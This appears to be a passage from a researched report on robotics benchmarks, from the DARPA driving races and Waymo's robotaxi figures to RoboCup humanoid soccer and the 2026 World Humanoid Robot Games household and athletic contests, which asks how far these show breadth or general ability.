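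The sensors have a similar history. The vehicle with the loose wire in 2005 belonged to a team from Velodyne, then a maker of loudspeakers. By 2007 Velodyne was supplying a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. Boss and several rivals carried one. Urmson and colleagues thought it nearly met the needs of urban driving, but found it too coarse at long range and too unwieldy for a commercial car.

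The races also encouraged the use of detailed maps. Roads rarely change shape, so a car can store their layout and focus on locating itself. Junior reduced its position error from about a metre to a few centimetres by comparing lane markings with its map. Urmson and colleagues proposed mapping whole countries this way, with software that would detect when a road no longer matched the map.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet is concentrated in a few of them. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five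 areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, summarises those for July to September 2026:

| Measure, California | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides | 4.08 million, including a record 1.53 million in September |
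| Miles driven | 33.3 million, 47.9% of them without a passenger |
| Stops for remote assistance | 161,824, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Collisions, including the slightest contact | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

The number of rides in September was 50% higher than a year earlier. The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures. That rate is hard to compare with human drivers' because people seldom report slight bumps. Waymo's researchers have reported in peer-reviewed comparisons that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have on similar roads, but they were assessing their own employer's cars.

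The service is still very expensive to build. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the same three months, on revenue of $372 million. At that rate, the division loses the equivalent of Stanley's prize about every two hours.

### Why a winning run was not a service

Autonomous vehicles took 19 months to progress from covering 5% of a desert course to finishing a whole one. The first public driverless service came 15 years later, partly because a few hundred miles of successful driving are very weak evidence of safety.

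Stanley drove the final 418 miles of its testing without a failure. A car that fails on average once every 140 miles would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the team's result could rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only failure rates higher than that. A car with that failure rate would have about a 39% chance of finishing a 132-mile race, so it could win a prize with some luck, but it would fail too often to be useful as a taxi.

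Thrun's article gives nearly 6 million accidents and 42,000 deaths a year on American roads. Americans were then driving about 3 trillion miles a year, so there was about one accident every 500,000 miles and one death every 70 million. At that death rate, a company would need over 200 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, and more if any deaths occurred. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo has passed 300 million autonomous miles. That total somewhat overstates the evidence, because the company changed its software and the roads it used as those miles accumulated.

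The larger difficulty is that there are so many kinds of rare events. Suppose there were 10,000 odd situations, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and a car met each one once in a million miles. It would meet one or two in a 132-mile race. Waymo's cars in California, which together drive about 360,000 miles a day, would meet about 3,600 a day. Teaching the cars to handle 100 of the situations would eliminate only 1% of those problems. Engineers can therefore quickly increase the number of difficult situations a car handles while hardly making the service more dependable.

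Urmson and colleagues anticipated this problem. They tested Boss on more than 250 scripted situations, but warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test" and produce a car that passed every script but failed in a varied world. They added sessions in which human drivers did whatever they liked around the car, which helped but could not prove the system correct. Even on a closed course, Boss met a problem that no script had covered. Just before the final, a giant video screen near the start apparently jammed the satellite signal Boss needed, and the organisers had to switch the screen off.

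Their most practical suggestion was to let the car ask for help. Boss might have done so three times in the final, about once every 18 miles, which they estimated would have saved 15 minutes. Waymo's cars in California similarly stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles in the summer of 2026, on public streets with pedestrians and traffic lights. If those stops occurred independently, a Waymo car driving as far as Stanley did in the 2005 race, where the rules didn't allow such help, would have a 47% chance of needing it at least once.

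The arrangement works because a car that can detect when it is in difficulty and stop safely does not have to resolve every rare event alone. The races rewarded never needing a person, while a taxi service can accept some help as long as mistakes rarely hurt anyone. Whether mistakes can be corrected also explains part of the difference between driving and language. A recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong is useful because a reader can usually correct the errors afterwards, which is impossible with a collision.

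### General models or engineering for one task?

Stanley and Boss were engineered for one task. They learned some things from data, such as the colour of a road or how hard a jolt to tolerate, but people decided what the vehicles should learn and how their components fitted together. Designs of this kind won the races, but in language processing, networks trained on huge amounts of text outperformed them.

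General-purpose language models cannot have been necessary for the first driverless service either, since it opened two years before ChatGPT. They may matter more now that Waymo's researchers have adapted Google's Gemini to driving, much as other researchers fine-tuned language models to parse sentences.

Waymo's expansion gives some indirect evidence about how well its system generalises. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company accepted Dallas riders from a waiting list for about six months before opening to everyone in August 2026, and it still had to test its cars on the city's freeways without a person at the wheel. San Diego and Tampa went from first public rides to open access in about six weeks. That would hardly be possible if Waymo had to rebuild the software for each city, so a good deal of the driving skill must transfer. But freeways remain a separate step, and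 Waymo stopped all freeway driving for more than two months in 2026. Permits, depots and demand also affect the timing, so the dates are only a rough guide to what the software can do.

A robotaxi that can apply what it learned in Dallas to driving in Tampa is general only within driving. A person who can drive can usually also change a tyre or carry a suitcase upstairs, and a robotaxi can do neither. DARPA's next robot contest, which began in 2012, had robots drive a vehicle, then get out and use their hands.

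## How far has robot soccer come?

RoboCup's founders want a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the World Cup holders under FIFA's official rules, according to the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?* They set this goal in 1997 and allowed about half a century to reach it. In July 2026, humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time, though they were less than a metre tall.

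### Why soccer and not chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the year of the first RoboCup. RoboCup's founders considered chess too abstract to be the next challenge and wanted one that combined AI with a physical body, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). A chess program has complete information, can compute while nothing moves, and can have a person move the pieces. A soccer robot has only what its own camera picks up, must act while the ball is rolling, and may fall over. It also has to cooperate with teammates that have a different view of the game. In The Jakarta Post's *Watch out Messi, here come the footballers at RoboCup* (2017), Itsuki Noda of RoboCup said that teamwork had been "a completely unresearched area for computer engineers".

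The DARPA vehicles also had to act in real time with incomplete information, but nobody on the course was trying to make them fail.

### What each league leaves out

Most of the soccer leagues remove part of the problem so that teams can concentrate on the rest. The simulation leagues remove the hardware, since every player is a program running in a shared simulator. Small Size robots have wheels, so they don't have to balance, and equipment outside the robots handles much of the sensing and control. Inside Science describes one team whose overhead cameras tracked a coloured dot on each robot while computers on the sidelines sent commands 15 times a second. Middle Size robots also have wheels but carry their own sensors. They play five a side with an ordinary soccer ball on an 18-by-12-metre pitch, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's report *Soccer robots again world champion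 and defend title at home next year*.

Until 2025, RoboCup had two main leagues for humanoids. In the Standard Platform League, every team used the same small robot, the Nao, so matches compared the teams' software. The Humanoid League let teams build their own robots, within limits meant to keep the robots' bodies and senses human-like.

RoboCup merged the two into the Humanoid Soccer League for 2026. The organisers argued in RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* that a single set of rules would make approaches easier to compare. A robot must have a head, a torso, two arms and two legs in roughly human proportions, and must walk on its feet. The rules ban the laser range finders that guided Stanley, along with compasses and all-round cameras. Teams may still use radio, and RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) allows each team up to 12,000 short messages a game.

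### What a robot does each second

B-Human, which Bremen's university runs jointly with DFKI, a German AI research centre, publishes most of its code. Its documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. Find the ball and the other robots. A neural network looks for them in the camera image 60 times a second.
2. Work out where the robot itself is. Most teams' software keeps many guesses about its position and favours those that fit the field markings in view.
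3. If the ball is missing, search for it. The software scatters imaginary balls over the pitch, moves any that the robot has looked at and not found, and directs the robot to look where they are densest.
4. Choose a role, such as defender or midfielder, and a place to stand.
5. Walk, kick or get up. A neural network sets new target angles for the joints 50 times a second.

According to B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026), the team replaced all its earlier methods for walking, kicking and standing up with networks trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a simulated robot tries out movements, a program scores the results, and the network's parameters shift towards whatever scored well. The walking network receives the torso's tilt and rotation and the positions of 12 or 13 joints over the last fifth of a second, along with the requested speed and direction. The kicking network also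 receives the ball's position and speed and the intended direction of the kick.

To learn to kick, the simulated robot started at varying distances from the ball and had to walk up to it, go around it if necessary, and kick it in a given direction at a given speed. In *Team Description for RoboCup 2026*, Röfer, Laue and colleagues (2026) report adapting *Booster Gym* (2025), a free training tool from the Chinese company that makes the robots. They had to work around faults in the simulator, such as unrealistic friction with the floor. The real robots walked at up to 1.5 metres a second and kicked the ball at up to 10. They could also kick it a metre into the air, which created a new problem because the team's software had always estimated the ball's position by assuming it was on the ground.

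People still write the tactics. In B-Human's *Position Role*, the software gives each possible position p several scores between 0 and 1 and, in the usual version, multiplies them:

R(p) = r₁(p) × r₂(p) × … × rₙ(p)

One score is lower near the edge of the pitch, and another is lower near the ball, so that a robot keeps out of the way of the teammate playing it. A midfielder gets a higher score when far from the nearest teammate, and a defender when near the line from the ball to the centre of the goal. The software multiplies the scores, so a zero for any of them rules a position out. It then shifts the position in small steps towards higher values of R.

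This is still a pipeline, like Stanley's, with learned components for vision and movement and hand-written formulas between them. In language processing, by contrast, a single trained network replaced nearly the whole pipeline.

### RoboCup 2026

The 2026 tournament in Incheon, South Korea, attracted 364 teams from 45 countries and regions across all its events, as 陈 (2026), in *清华团队卫冕机器人世界杯人形机器人足球大型组冠军*, reported for a Chinese science newspaper. The Humanoid Soccer League had three divisions, with these results from RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026):

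| Division | Maximum height and weight | Teams | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 110 cm, 15 kg | 18 | Invic (Wuhan) 6–3 Hamburg Bit-Bots |
| Middle | 125 cm, 25 kg | 16 | B-Human (Bremen) 6–0 HTWK Robots (Leipzig) |
| Large | 190 cm, 80 kg | 22 | Tsinghua Hephaestus (Beijing) 6–2 CAU Mountain&Sea (Beijing) |

The Large final was 1–1 at half-time, and then Tsinghua scored five times. B-Human won all eight of its games in the Middle Division, by a combined 73 goals to 3.

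After the official competition, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in the eleven-a-side match. RoboCup announced it as a "full-sized soccer game", but it lasted only one half, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026), and the robots were 95 centimetres tall and played on a scaled-down field, according to Electronics For You's *RoboCup advances autonomous robot football* (2026). The magazine also credits reinforcement learning for the winners' passing strategies, but B-Human mentions it only for movement in its change log. The team designed a separate strategy for this match and had to find a faster way of assigning positions because the old one could not place ten outfield players in real time.

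All 22 of those robots came from one company, Booster Robotics. Across the tournament, 38 teams used its robots, up from 5 the year before, and those teams won every humanoid division, according to the Xinhua news agency report *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (刘 and 魏, 2026).

### The same body for everyone

In 2024, the champion adult-size team, from UCLA, still used a robot it had built itself. Buying a robot saves a team years of mechanical work, and Booster also lent robots to teams that didn't have enough. Davidson (2026), in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*, links the new robots to the growth of the class for the largest robots from 4 teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

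Comparisons within a year are more informative when teams use the same robot. Every team in the Middle Division used the same model, so B-Human's huge margins must come mainly from its software. Many rivals relied on the manufacturer's movements, while B-Human trained its own. Results also varied widely at an earlier tournament in China where all the teams had identical robots, according to Cursor's *Tech United ends in Humanoid Robot Games prelims*, an article in a Dutch university magazine. The robots are not always quite identical, though. In Incheon, the University of Texas team, UT Austin Villa, borrowed a robot with different cameras and firmware, and spent much of the first two days adapting to it and to the larger field.

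Comparisons between years are much harder. The robots of 2026 are faster than the Nao and kick much better, but part of that improvement came with the hardware teams bought. Scores don't help, because opponents bought better robots too. *Dueling Behavior Leveraging Advanced Motion Control for the NAO Robot* (Reichenberg and Röfer, 2026) reports that B-Human won by an average of 8.11 goals to 0.05 over five years on the Nao. In 2026 its average was similar, at about 9.1 to 0.4.

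Parsing researchers avoided this problem by keeping the same test sentences for decades. Soccer's nearest equivalent would be a fixed opponent. The organisers could keep B-Human's published 2026 code and have later teams play against it, most easily in the 3D simulation league, where teams now choose between simulated versions of the same two Booster robots (RoboCup, 2026). They could also measure skills directly. RoboCup's draft *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) proposed recording each robot's top speed over five seconds, how long it takes to cover the last metre before a kick, and how far its kicks land from their target. These measurements would track progress from year to year, but they wouldn't separate the effects of better motors from those of better software.

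Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, said in AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that committing to one standard robot could hold the league back, because today's best model may be out of date in a year or two. The rules therefore still allow other makes and home-built robots, though few of the leading teams now seem to want them.

### Compared with human play

In 2014 the organisers drew up a timetable for reaching the 2050 goal, RoboCup's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014). The Large Division of 2026 was well behind it:

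| | Planned for 2025 | Large Division, 2026 | Full human game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch length | 30 m | 14 m (rules allow up to 22 m) | 90–120 m |
| Players a side | Up to 6 | 3 (rules allow up to 5) | 11 |

Under the timetable, robots were to play against amateur adults by 2030 and under full FIFA conditions by 2040. By 2022, the organisers had proposed abandoning fixed dates and instead changing the rules when the robots' performance justified it, arguing that research advances through breakthroughs.

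B-Human's robots walk at up to 1.5 metres a second, which is a brisk walk for a person and about an eighth of Usain Bolt's peak speed. The best teams pass well, but their robots can still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. UT Austin Villa finished fourth in the Large Division, and its robot repeatedly tried to pass from free kicks when it had no teammates on the field. Its striker also took so long to line up shots that defenders had time to block them.

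The robots have become sturdier. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues wrote in *The human in the loop* (2024) that human-sized robots still needed a person walking behind to catch them. By 2025 the organisers had removed these handlers, and under RoboCup's *Newsletter #2* a robot that cannot get up by itself is penalised.

Most matches against people have involved wheeled robots, which can reach 4 metres a second. Each year the Middle Size champions play a team of RoboCup trustees. The robots first scored in 2014, but as of 2024 the trustees had always won. In one of these games the robots' only goal came from a defender's long pass to a striker, according to theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports*.

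Wheeled robots beat professionals once, in 2022. Eindhoven's team came back from three goals down to draw 4–4 with the women of the Portuguese club Vitória SC, then won on penalties. The team's own university, TU/e, acknowledges in *Tech United recaptures European robot soccer title in Portugal* that the women were nowhere near full strength and left the robots a lot of space. Humanoids are further behind. Rossi played on a human team that beat the champion humanoids in 2025, and found the robots "surprisingly fast".

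### What would count as a fair win

FIFA's rules were written for people, so they don't limit a player's size or shape. In the introduction to the 2024 paper, Peter Stone and Maike Paetzel-Prüsmann point out that a robot as big as the goal would be an unbeatable goalkeeper, and one with a built-in cannon an unbeatable striker. Neither robot would impress anybody, even if it won. Chess never had this problem, because a computer could choose its moves by any method and still be playing chess.

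An earlier essay, by Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010), in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, suggested extra conditions, which the 2024 paper summarises:

- No robot may be so fast, strong or precise that it no longer seems human-like.
- Teammates must differ somewhat in their abilities.
- They may communicate only through sounds that people can hear.
- A robot coach must have no advantages over a human one.

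Current robots break the third condition whenever they use the radio. The 2024 paper also raises the question of whether a match would still be soccer if one program controlled every player.

People would also have to be willing to play. Rossi and colleagues work out what happens if a 40-kilogram wheeled robot hits someone at 4 metres a second and stops within a hundredth of a second:

force = mass × speed / time = 40 × 4 / 0.01 = 16,000 newtons

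That is roughly the weight of a 1.6-tonne car. Padding would lengthen the collision and reduce the force. The robots could also avoid contact, but people would soon learn that they can take the ball by running straight at a robot that always gives way. The paper notes that some drivers already behave more recklessly around self-driving cars for the same reason. It concludes that human players may have to accept some risk of injury.

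RoboCup is approaching such matches gradually. It expects to raise the Small Division's size limits over the next few years and eventually keep only two categories, one for robots that can play with children up to age ten and one for robots that can play with teenagers and adults.

### Would the winners need general intelligence?

In a BBC interview, Oxford professor Sandra Wachter stressed the mental side of soccer. Players have a second or two to notice an opening, and using it often takes intuition, trust and communication. The proposed conditions would make this harder for robots. Without radio, they would have to shout to one another, and they would also have to read the intentions of people trying to mislead them. They might also need to judge matters outside the game, such as when to stop and help an injured opponent.

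But soccer also has features that suit a specialized system. The rules are fixed, the score is clear, and a simulator can supply far more practice than any human gets. Deep Blue became the world's best chess player but could do nothing else. In April 2026 AIhub reported that a Sony robot had beaten professional table tennis players, so physical speed and skill do not seem to require generality either, at least in a sport without teammates. When RoboCup participants ranked 12 research areas by importance for the 2050 match, they put locomotion first and understanding natural language last.

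A robot team could therefore probably win the World Cup match without general intelligence. Winning would still be a major achievement in perception and movement, which matters for definitions of AGI that include physical skill. How much a win showed about the robots' intelligence would depend on the fairness conditions, since a team that could run twice as fast as its opponents would have little need for better tactics. Even under strict conditions, the match would not test whether the robots could do household tasks such as clearing a table, which RoboCup leaves to a separate league.

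## What do races, rescue trials and household contests show about robots' breadth?

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing, balancing and grasping, these skills feel effortless and we underestimate how much computation they need. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we still do it slowly.

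If Moravec was right, spectators will tend to misjudge robot contests. A machine that outruns every human looks more impressive than one that folds trousers, but folding them may depend on more of the abilities that machines lack. Contests that give one robot several unrelated jobs are a better guide than any single event, and they are the closest robotics has come to measuring breadth.

### Rescue by remote control

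After the vehicle races, DARPA held the Robotics Challenge, which ended in June 2015 with a final in Pomona, California. Twenty-three teams sent robots, most of them roughly human-shaped, through a mock disaster site. Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs.

DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, won $2 million by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Only two other robots completed all eight. Many of the rest fell, some while getting out of the vehicle and others while opening the door. DRC-Hubo had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll over flat ground instead of walking.

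Unlike the desert vehicles, the rescue robots had human operators throughout. Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* that the organisers severely limited the data link for most of the tasks, so the operators got very little feedback. This gave teams a reason to automate the details. For example, an operator could mark a valve on a screen and leave the software to plan how the arm would reach it.

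The result is therefore mainly evidence about robots' physical abilities. By 2015, a machine could drive, cut and climb, very slowly, if people supplied most of the judgement. The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, which ran from 2018 to 2022, separated physical ability from judgement even more clearly. Its judges operated the robots themselves after at most an hour of training, so the contest tested how well a robot let its operator see and act through it.

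### Eleven years of household tests

RoboCup's household league, RoboCup@Home, has required autonomy since it began in 2006. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) reviewed its first eleven years in *RoboCup@Home*, drawing on their own experience as competitors and referees. In 2007, a robot drove straight towards a box on the floor, detected a marker stuck to it and tried to pick up the box. In 2013, the champion opened a bottle of beer and handed it to the league's founder. Other robots poured pancake mixture and helped a person carry a table.

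These successes came from open demonstrations, in which teams chose the task and could make last-minute adjustments. Scores on the standard tests were much lower for anything that involved handling objects. In 2017, the best team earned 72.5% of the available points for helping a person carry things, a test that mostly involved following the person and finding the way. The best scores were 6.0% for putting away groceries and 5.1% for setting a table. Most of the robots' grippers could lift no more than about 1.25 kilograms, less than the weight of a full 1.5-litre bottle.

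The best score for handling objects had been 42.5% in 2015. It fell later because the organisers replaced simple tests with harder ones, not because the robots had become worse, and Matamoros and colleagues warn that scores from different years are not comparable. Making tests harder whenever teams improve can drive progress, but it leaves a league without a long record of comparable scores like the one for parsing.

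Language was also an obstacle. By 2014, the robots were so bad at taking spoken orders that the organisers tested speech recognition separately and let teams enter commands in other ways, such as with printed codes. The robots still struggled, and the organisers concluded that the problem was parsing the commands rather than recognising the words. Large language models should have removed much of this obstacle since then. The trouble with groceries and tables was different, because a robot can understand an order perfectly and still fail to handle the objects.

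### Faster than any person

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The winner, built by the phone maker Honor, is called "Flash" in some English reports and "Lightning" in others. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that only six robots finished the previous year's race, each taking more than two and a half hours with an operator guiding it the whole way.

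The course had slopes of up to 8% and several nearly right-angled turns. Robots could run with or without remote control. The organisers ranked them together but multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, so a remotely controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to tie with the winner. Nearly 40% of the robots could run autonomously, with staff following in vehicles in case a battery ran low or overheated.

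Four months later, Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games. According to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), the number of teams had grown from 280 to 666 since the first games in 2025, and the number of robots from over 500 to 2,056. Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) gives the winning results for both years:

| Event | Robots, 2025 | Robots, 2026 | Human record |
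|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| High jump | 0.95 m | 3.40 m | 2.45 m |

The robots jumped from a standing start, whereas the human record allows a run-up. All five finalists in the 100 metres beat Usain Bolt's time.

Much of the improvement came from more powerful machines, so it is weaker evidence against Moravec than it first appears. He expected bodily skills such as running to be hard for machines. Speed alone doesn't demonstrate such skill, since a car can also outrun a person. People's Daily Online's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) quotes Han Gang, a motion-control engineer at the centre that built the winning sprinter, Tiangong Ultra. He credits stronger joints, better batteries and lighter materials, along with better control software.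 Tiangong Ultra was also designed specifically for track events.

Running on a track suits reinforcement learning unusually well because the ground is flat, the goal is clear, and a simulated robot can practise the same stride millions of times. The robots did much worse in less regular conditions. The Beijing News reported that one team from the same Beijing centre won a 400-metre race on the flat in 45.66 seconds, including a time penalty. The next day it won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes 11 seconds, more than five times as long (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). The obstacle races were also the only athletic events that did not require full autonomy.

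Some robot sprinters could not stop after the finish and crashed into the wall behind it. Engineers told the business newspaper Yicai that the wall was too close to the line and that the robots could stop properly in training. Other robots collapsed when the starting gun fired. People who can run 100 metres can nearly always stop afterwards, so we can infer related skills from a person's good time but not from a robot's.

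### Housework for points

The same games included 21 contests based on jobs. 陈 (2026) reported in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会50个赛项确定* that six would take place in real workplaces, including a school library and hotel rooms, and others in full-scale replicas in the stadium. The following table covers six of the 21.

| Contest | Tasks | Time limit | Teams | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Tidy a room, fold clothes, wash and hang laundry | 30 min | 38 | Galbot, 305 points |
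| Restaurant | Pick up food with tongs, heat it, pour a drink | 20 min | 16 | Galbot, in 6 min 55 s |
| Supermarket | Pick an order, restock shelves, return misplaced goods | 20 min | Not reported | Galbot, which also took second and third |
| Hotel | Deliver luggage, restock a room, make the bed | 30 min | More than 10 | Not reported |
| Library | Collect returns, shelve books, correct misplaced ones | 30 min | Not reported | AgiBot |
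| Firefighting | Identify two hazards, shut three valves, use an extinguisher | 30 min | 23 | AgiBot |

*Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes the rules of the household contest, held in an apartment in Beijing. A robot could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for doing the laundry, for a total of 300. It lost points for collisions, dropping things and crossing boundaries. When a voice announced partway through that a parcel had arrived, the robot had to stop, bring the parcel inside and return to its chores. If a human intervened, the organisers counted the whole run as remote control and halved its weighting.

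A cup is much easier for a robot to handle than a shirt, because six numbers fully describe its position, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. A shirt can fold in endless ways and takes a new shape each time the robot picks it up. *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, makes this comparison and calls the restaurant contest a good example of Moravec's paradox. To turn a microwave's timer, a robot has to give way slightly when it meets resistance, since one that moves rigidly to a calculated position could break the knob if it is a millimetre off. The parcel task tests whether the robot can still keep track of which chores it has finished after it moves to another room.

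Galbot, a Beijing robotics company, won the household contest with an autonomous robot. It scored 305 points, which Beijing Youth Daily's website calls nearly perfect. That is more than Tao's rules allow, so there were presumably bonus points or a late change to the scale. The same article, which reads like publicity for Galbot, mentions only 16 teams, which may be the number in the final. Afterwards, each team had up to five chances to repeat its skills as a check against cheating. Galbot's robot earned full marks on the first attempt, so its result was probably not luck. The runner-up, a robot entered by Harbin Engineering University and a materials company, also did every task autonomously, according to *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩* (赵, 2026).

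Some of the apparently enormous improvement on the 5.1% for setting a table in 2017 is surely real, but the tasks and the scoring were different. The results also reveal little about the typical entry, because news reports give the medallists and a few winning scores but no completion rates and no count of autonomous runs. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) describes the firefighting contest in detail, but the reports omit how many robots shut all three valves and how many did so without an operator. The contest therefore cannot be treated as a repeat of the 2015 valve task.

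### What the choice of remote control reveals

Most teams in the household, restaurant and supermarket contests chose to control their robots remotely, even though this halved their points. A team that cares only about its score would do this only if it expected its robot to earn less than half as many points alone as with a human operator.

Some teams had other reasons for using an operator. One contestant told 雷峰网 that losing half the points hurt, but was better than having the robot freeze or wreck the kitchen. A new team may also have had no autonomous software to enter. Even so, the choice is informative, because the robot's body is the same with or without an operator. If the robot does far better with one, its software is limiting it more than its motors or fingers are.

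In the half-marathon, remote control carried a penalty of only 20%, yet nearly 40% of the robots could run on their own. In the household contest, most teams still used remote control despite a far larger penalty. Different teams entered the two events, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that autonomy is much further along in running than in housework.

The share of autonomous robots seems to be rising. A student who competed in the emergency-response contest told Beijing Daily that more teams had entered in autonomous mode than the year before. Gong Xiao, of the organising committee, said autonomous robots had done better in the heats than many people expected. But slight changes in an object's material, softness or angle could still cause mistakes.

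### Robot policies built on vision-language models

A policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers used to write a separate one for each task, or train it from scratch. Many newer policies start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned to answer questions about pictures by training on images and text from the web. Developers train this network further on recordings of robots at work, many of which come from people operating the robots remotely. The resulting vision-language-action model works in a loop:

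1. The model receives the latest camera images, usually along with the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. It outputs the next short stretch of movement, often about a second.
3. The robot carries out some or all of this movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, expressed each movement as a string of numbers, so the network could output it like a sentence. Its developers hoped that knowledge from the web would carry over to objects the robot had never handled. If the network had learned from pictures what a dinosaur looks like, the robot might pick up a toy one on request, even though no recording showed it doing so. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

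Those tests mostly involved short tasks on a table or counter. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence went further with π0.5, a model that controlled a wheeled, two-armed robot in homes that were not in its training data. The robot could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket, and tidy a whole bedroom in several stages. When the developers varied the number of places in the training data, they found that a model trained on about 100 places did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. This is probably the best evidence so far that household skills can carry over between homes, although the robot still made many mistakes.

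Longer tasks are much harder. Later in 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge set robots 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry, based on π0.5, earned only 26% of the available credit, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The organisers had supplied recorded demonstrations of every task, so none of them were new to the model.

The length of the tasks explains part of this gap. A robot that must get all 30 steps of a chore right needs a success rate of almost 98% per step to finish half the time. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again can finish more often, and people do this constantly without thinking. The parcel interruption is a good test partly because no fixed sequence of movements could deal with it.

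Galbot's AstraBrain is a related kind of model that predicts both how the scene in front of the robot will change and which movement to make next. Galbot used it for all three of its household, restaurant and supermarket victories. Another competitor, by contrast, told Beijing Daily that it used the same hardware in two contests but adjusted the software to the rules of each. If a single model can fold laundry, heat food and restock shelves, it is broader than a program that does only one of these.

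### Practising in the test room

The contests did not test robots in unfamiliar homes, however, because the organisers had built replicas of the settings where teams could train beforehand. China Central Television filmed one team collecting the same clothes-folding data again and again. 雷峰网 argues that Galbot did not need to train specially for the contest, since its model had already learned from the company's robot-run shops and pharmacies. But Galbot's founder, Wang He, told China Youth Daily that the robots had collected data in the contest setting during a set period beforehand, and that this was why they could not yet go straight to work in someone's home. Collecting the necessary data in a new home might currently take more time and effort than a person would need to do the chores.

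Wang's account is more believable because it plays down the victory. It also fits what others in the industry say. The leader of another team compared the models' ability to generalise to that of a primary-school pupil. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that success rates can approach 100% in controlled settings with enough data, but fall sharply when the object or surroundings change (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test*, 2026). These are general impressions rather than measurements, but the speakers all sell robots and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

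Parsers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, but most of their output remains usable. A robot that misjudges how soft an object is may drop it, and then every later step that depends on the object fails.

Robots also lack an equivalent of the enormous body of text that made language models so broad. People had already written that text for their own purposes before anyone trained a network on it, but nobody had been recording the forces and joint angles involved in folding trousers. At the end of the games, the organisers released over 2,500 hours of data from training and competition. That is about as long as a person is awake in five months, and much of the data comes from robots practising for the same few contests.

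This suggests modifying Moravec's paradox, because how easily a machine can practise a skill seems to matter at least as much as how long ago our ancestors acquired it. Robots have become superhuman at running but still struggle with clothes, even though running and folding laundry are both old bodily skills or close to them, and the paradox would lead us to expect both to be hard for machines. A simulator can imitate a running track quite accurately, but soft fabric and a stranger's cluttered bedroom are much harder to reproduce.

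A contest could test this directly by keeping the rooms secret until the robots arrive, but that would still be only a partial test. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) note that competitions use predefined tasks in controlled settings to make comparisons fair. They spent three years evaluating a library robot and two cleaning robots in increasingly realistic conditions, ending with public operation, and found that the same measurements no longer captured all the problems. They recommended a shared procedure for choosing measurements instead of a fixed set of scores, which suits the variety of real places but makes it harder to track progress from year to year.

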